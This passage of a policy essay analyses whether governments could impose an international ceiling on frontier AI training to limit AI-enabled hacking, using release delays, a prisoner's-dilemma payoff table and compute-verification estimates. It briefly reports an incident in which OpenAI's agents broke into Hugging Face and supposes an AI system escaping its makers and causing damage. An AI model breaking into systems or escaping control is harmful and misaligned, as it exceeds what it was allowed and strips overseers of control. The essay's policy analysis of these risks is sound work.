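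These countries train few of the largest models, so they could not impose a ceiling by themselves, but they could weaken one. A country that expects Washington to cut off its supply without warning has a good reason to build its own data centers, and a treaty would need the agreement of every additional country able to train a frontier model.

### What companies have held back

AI companies sometimes restrict or withhold their own models for safety reasons, so the idea of a ceiling would not be entirely new to them. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The table also lists the two releases that the government delayed.

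| Model | Who held it back | What ended the wait | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Fable 5, a stronger model with filters, went on general sale | About two months |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic, under the Commerce Department's order | The department withdrew its controls | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI announced a wide release | Two weeks or less |
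| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead | Under two months |

In each case, the public had the model or a successor within about two months. The companies kept training their next models while they delayed selling the current ones. Anthropic ended the delay for Mythos Preview when it thought its filters were good enough.

Some leaders and staff of AI companies now want the pace of AI development to slow. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees in July 2026, called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with the support of OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November he outlined a law that would require laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing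 and admit evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's plan is the closest the head of a leading laboratory has come to endorsing government control over training, but it sets no ceiling, and Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the wait to itself, according to Parekh. If coding ability doubles every five and a half months and all other research stopped during the wait, waiting two to three months in every doubling would lengthen each one by 36% to 55%. Other research would continue, so the actual delay would be smaller.

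*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal had a cool reception in Washington. Sacks had already asked in September why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The companies answer that a laboratory that slows down alone loses customers to one that does not. Their motives are still open to doubt, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process and startups do not, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) points out.

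According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its filing that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere develop and grow faster.

### The temptation to cheat

Governments face the same problem as the companies. Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that freezes training at today's frontier, and each then decides whether to keep it. The numbers below are invented. They measure how much better or worse off a country is than if both kept the treaty.

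A country that trains past the ceiling gains 4 from better software and other uses. Its stronger models also make hacking easier everywhere, because criminals get hold of them and accidents spread, so each country loses 3. If only one country trains past the ceiling, it gains another 2 in power over its rival, and the rival loses 2. The first number in each cell is for the United States and the second for China.

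| | China keeps the treaty | China breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the treaty** | 0, 0 | −5, +3 |
| **United States breaks it** | +3, −5 | −2, −2 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by breaking the treaty whether China keeps it (3 instead of 0) or breaks it (−2 instead of −5). China faces the same choice, so both break the treaty and end up at −2, although both would have preferred 0.

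The result depends on how much harm each country's stronger models do. If the harm were below 2 instead of 3, both countries would be better off with no treaty, because the gain of 4 would outweigh the combined harm from both countries' models. If the harm were above 6, each country would stop training even if the other went on, since its own models would hurt it more than they helped. The countries need a treaty and have a reason to cheat on it only if the harm is between 2 and 6.

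The dilemma is worse for hacking than for some other dangers because governments hack too. If a lead in hacking skill were worth 4 to the country that held it instead of 2, harm would have to exceed 8 before either country stopped on its own. American conduct suggests that the lead is worth a good deal. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview while the Defense Department, of which it is part, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. No government gains from an AI that nobody can control, so fear of losing control is a better basis for a treaty than fear of hackers.

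Real governments also face this choice repeatedly, so a country that expects its rival to retaliate next year has a reason to keep to the ceiling this year. But a lead in AI might be hard to reverse, which would make the threat of later retaliation a weaker deterrent.

### What could change the answer

As of December 2026, no major government appears close to accepting a training ceiling to contain hacking. Testing before release, filters and approval for particular customers cost less, and governments have already started using them. Four developments could make a ceiling more likely.

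A severe attack would raise the harm in the table above. The June shutdown shows how fast officials can act when they are frightened. It also suggests that they would first order a company by letter to withdraw a model, because a training ceiling takes much longer to arrange. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face prompted the Sanders–Casar bill, but Congress had not passed it five months later. An attack would probably have to stop hospitals, payments or electricity for days to prompt more than that.

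The source of the attack would matter as much as its size. If an AI system escaped its makers and caused the damage, Washington and Beijing would have a common problem. If one of them suspected the other of launching the attack, each would want stronger models for defense and retaliation. An attack with an open-weight model would turn attention to open models. OpenAI and Anthropic already describe these models to policymakers as a danger, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

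Reliable verification would reduce the reward for cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a secret training run with some probability, and the other country then resumes training early enough to cancel the cheater's lead. The cheater gets −2 if caught and +3 if not, so it gains on average only if the chance of detection is below 60%. Above that, each country does best by keeping the treaty as long as it expects the other to. Verification alone cannot create that expectation, because a country that believes its rival has already broken the treaty still does better by breaking it too.

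Inspectors could detect large training runs much more easily than small ones. At full speed, 100,000 H100 chips would need about four months to perform 10^27 operations, and a data center of that size is hard to hide. A run of 10^23 operations, the most that the MIRI treaty would let an owner add to an existing model, would take about 12 days on 100 such chips, which fit in a dozen or so servers. If practice on attacks needs only runs this small, inspectors could verify a ceiling on general ability while missing much of the training that matters for hacking.

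Governments would also find a ceiling easier to accept if its losses fell on everyone at once. In June, one company lost its best product while its competitors kept theirs, and allied governments lost tools without having a say. If a ceiling covered every leading laboratory, customers would have no better model to switch to, and a company could tell its shareholders that its rivals faced the same limit. Guaranteeing allied defenders access to the strongest existing models would address the EU's main complaint. Owners of half-built data centers and workers who had counted on the expansion would still lose more than others, and they would lobby for compensation or repeal.

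Governments could set the ceiling above the compute used in today's largest training runs, so that it would cost nothing at first. If those runs now use around 10^27 FLOP and grow fourfold a year, they would reach a ceiling of 10^28 in about 20 months. Politicians could vote for such a ceiling without taking anything away from programmers, and inspectors could practice before it restricted any training run.

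The ceiling will be hard to keep once companies reach it. By then they will have planned data centers around the next generation of models, and they will ask the government to raise the limit, as the software industry did when encryption exports were limited to 40-bit keys and later to 56-bit keys. Setting a fixed date to review the limit, using evidence on attacks and the state of defenses, might make raising it less of a concession to industry. But AI hacking skill would have grown for another 20 months in the meantime.
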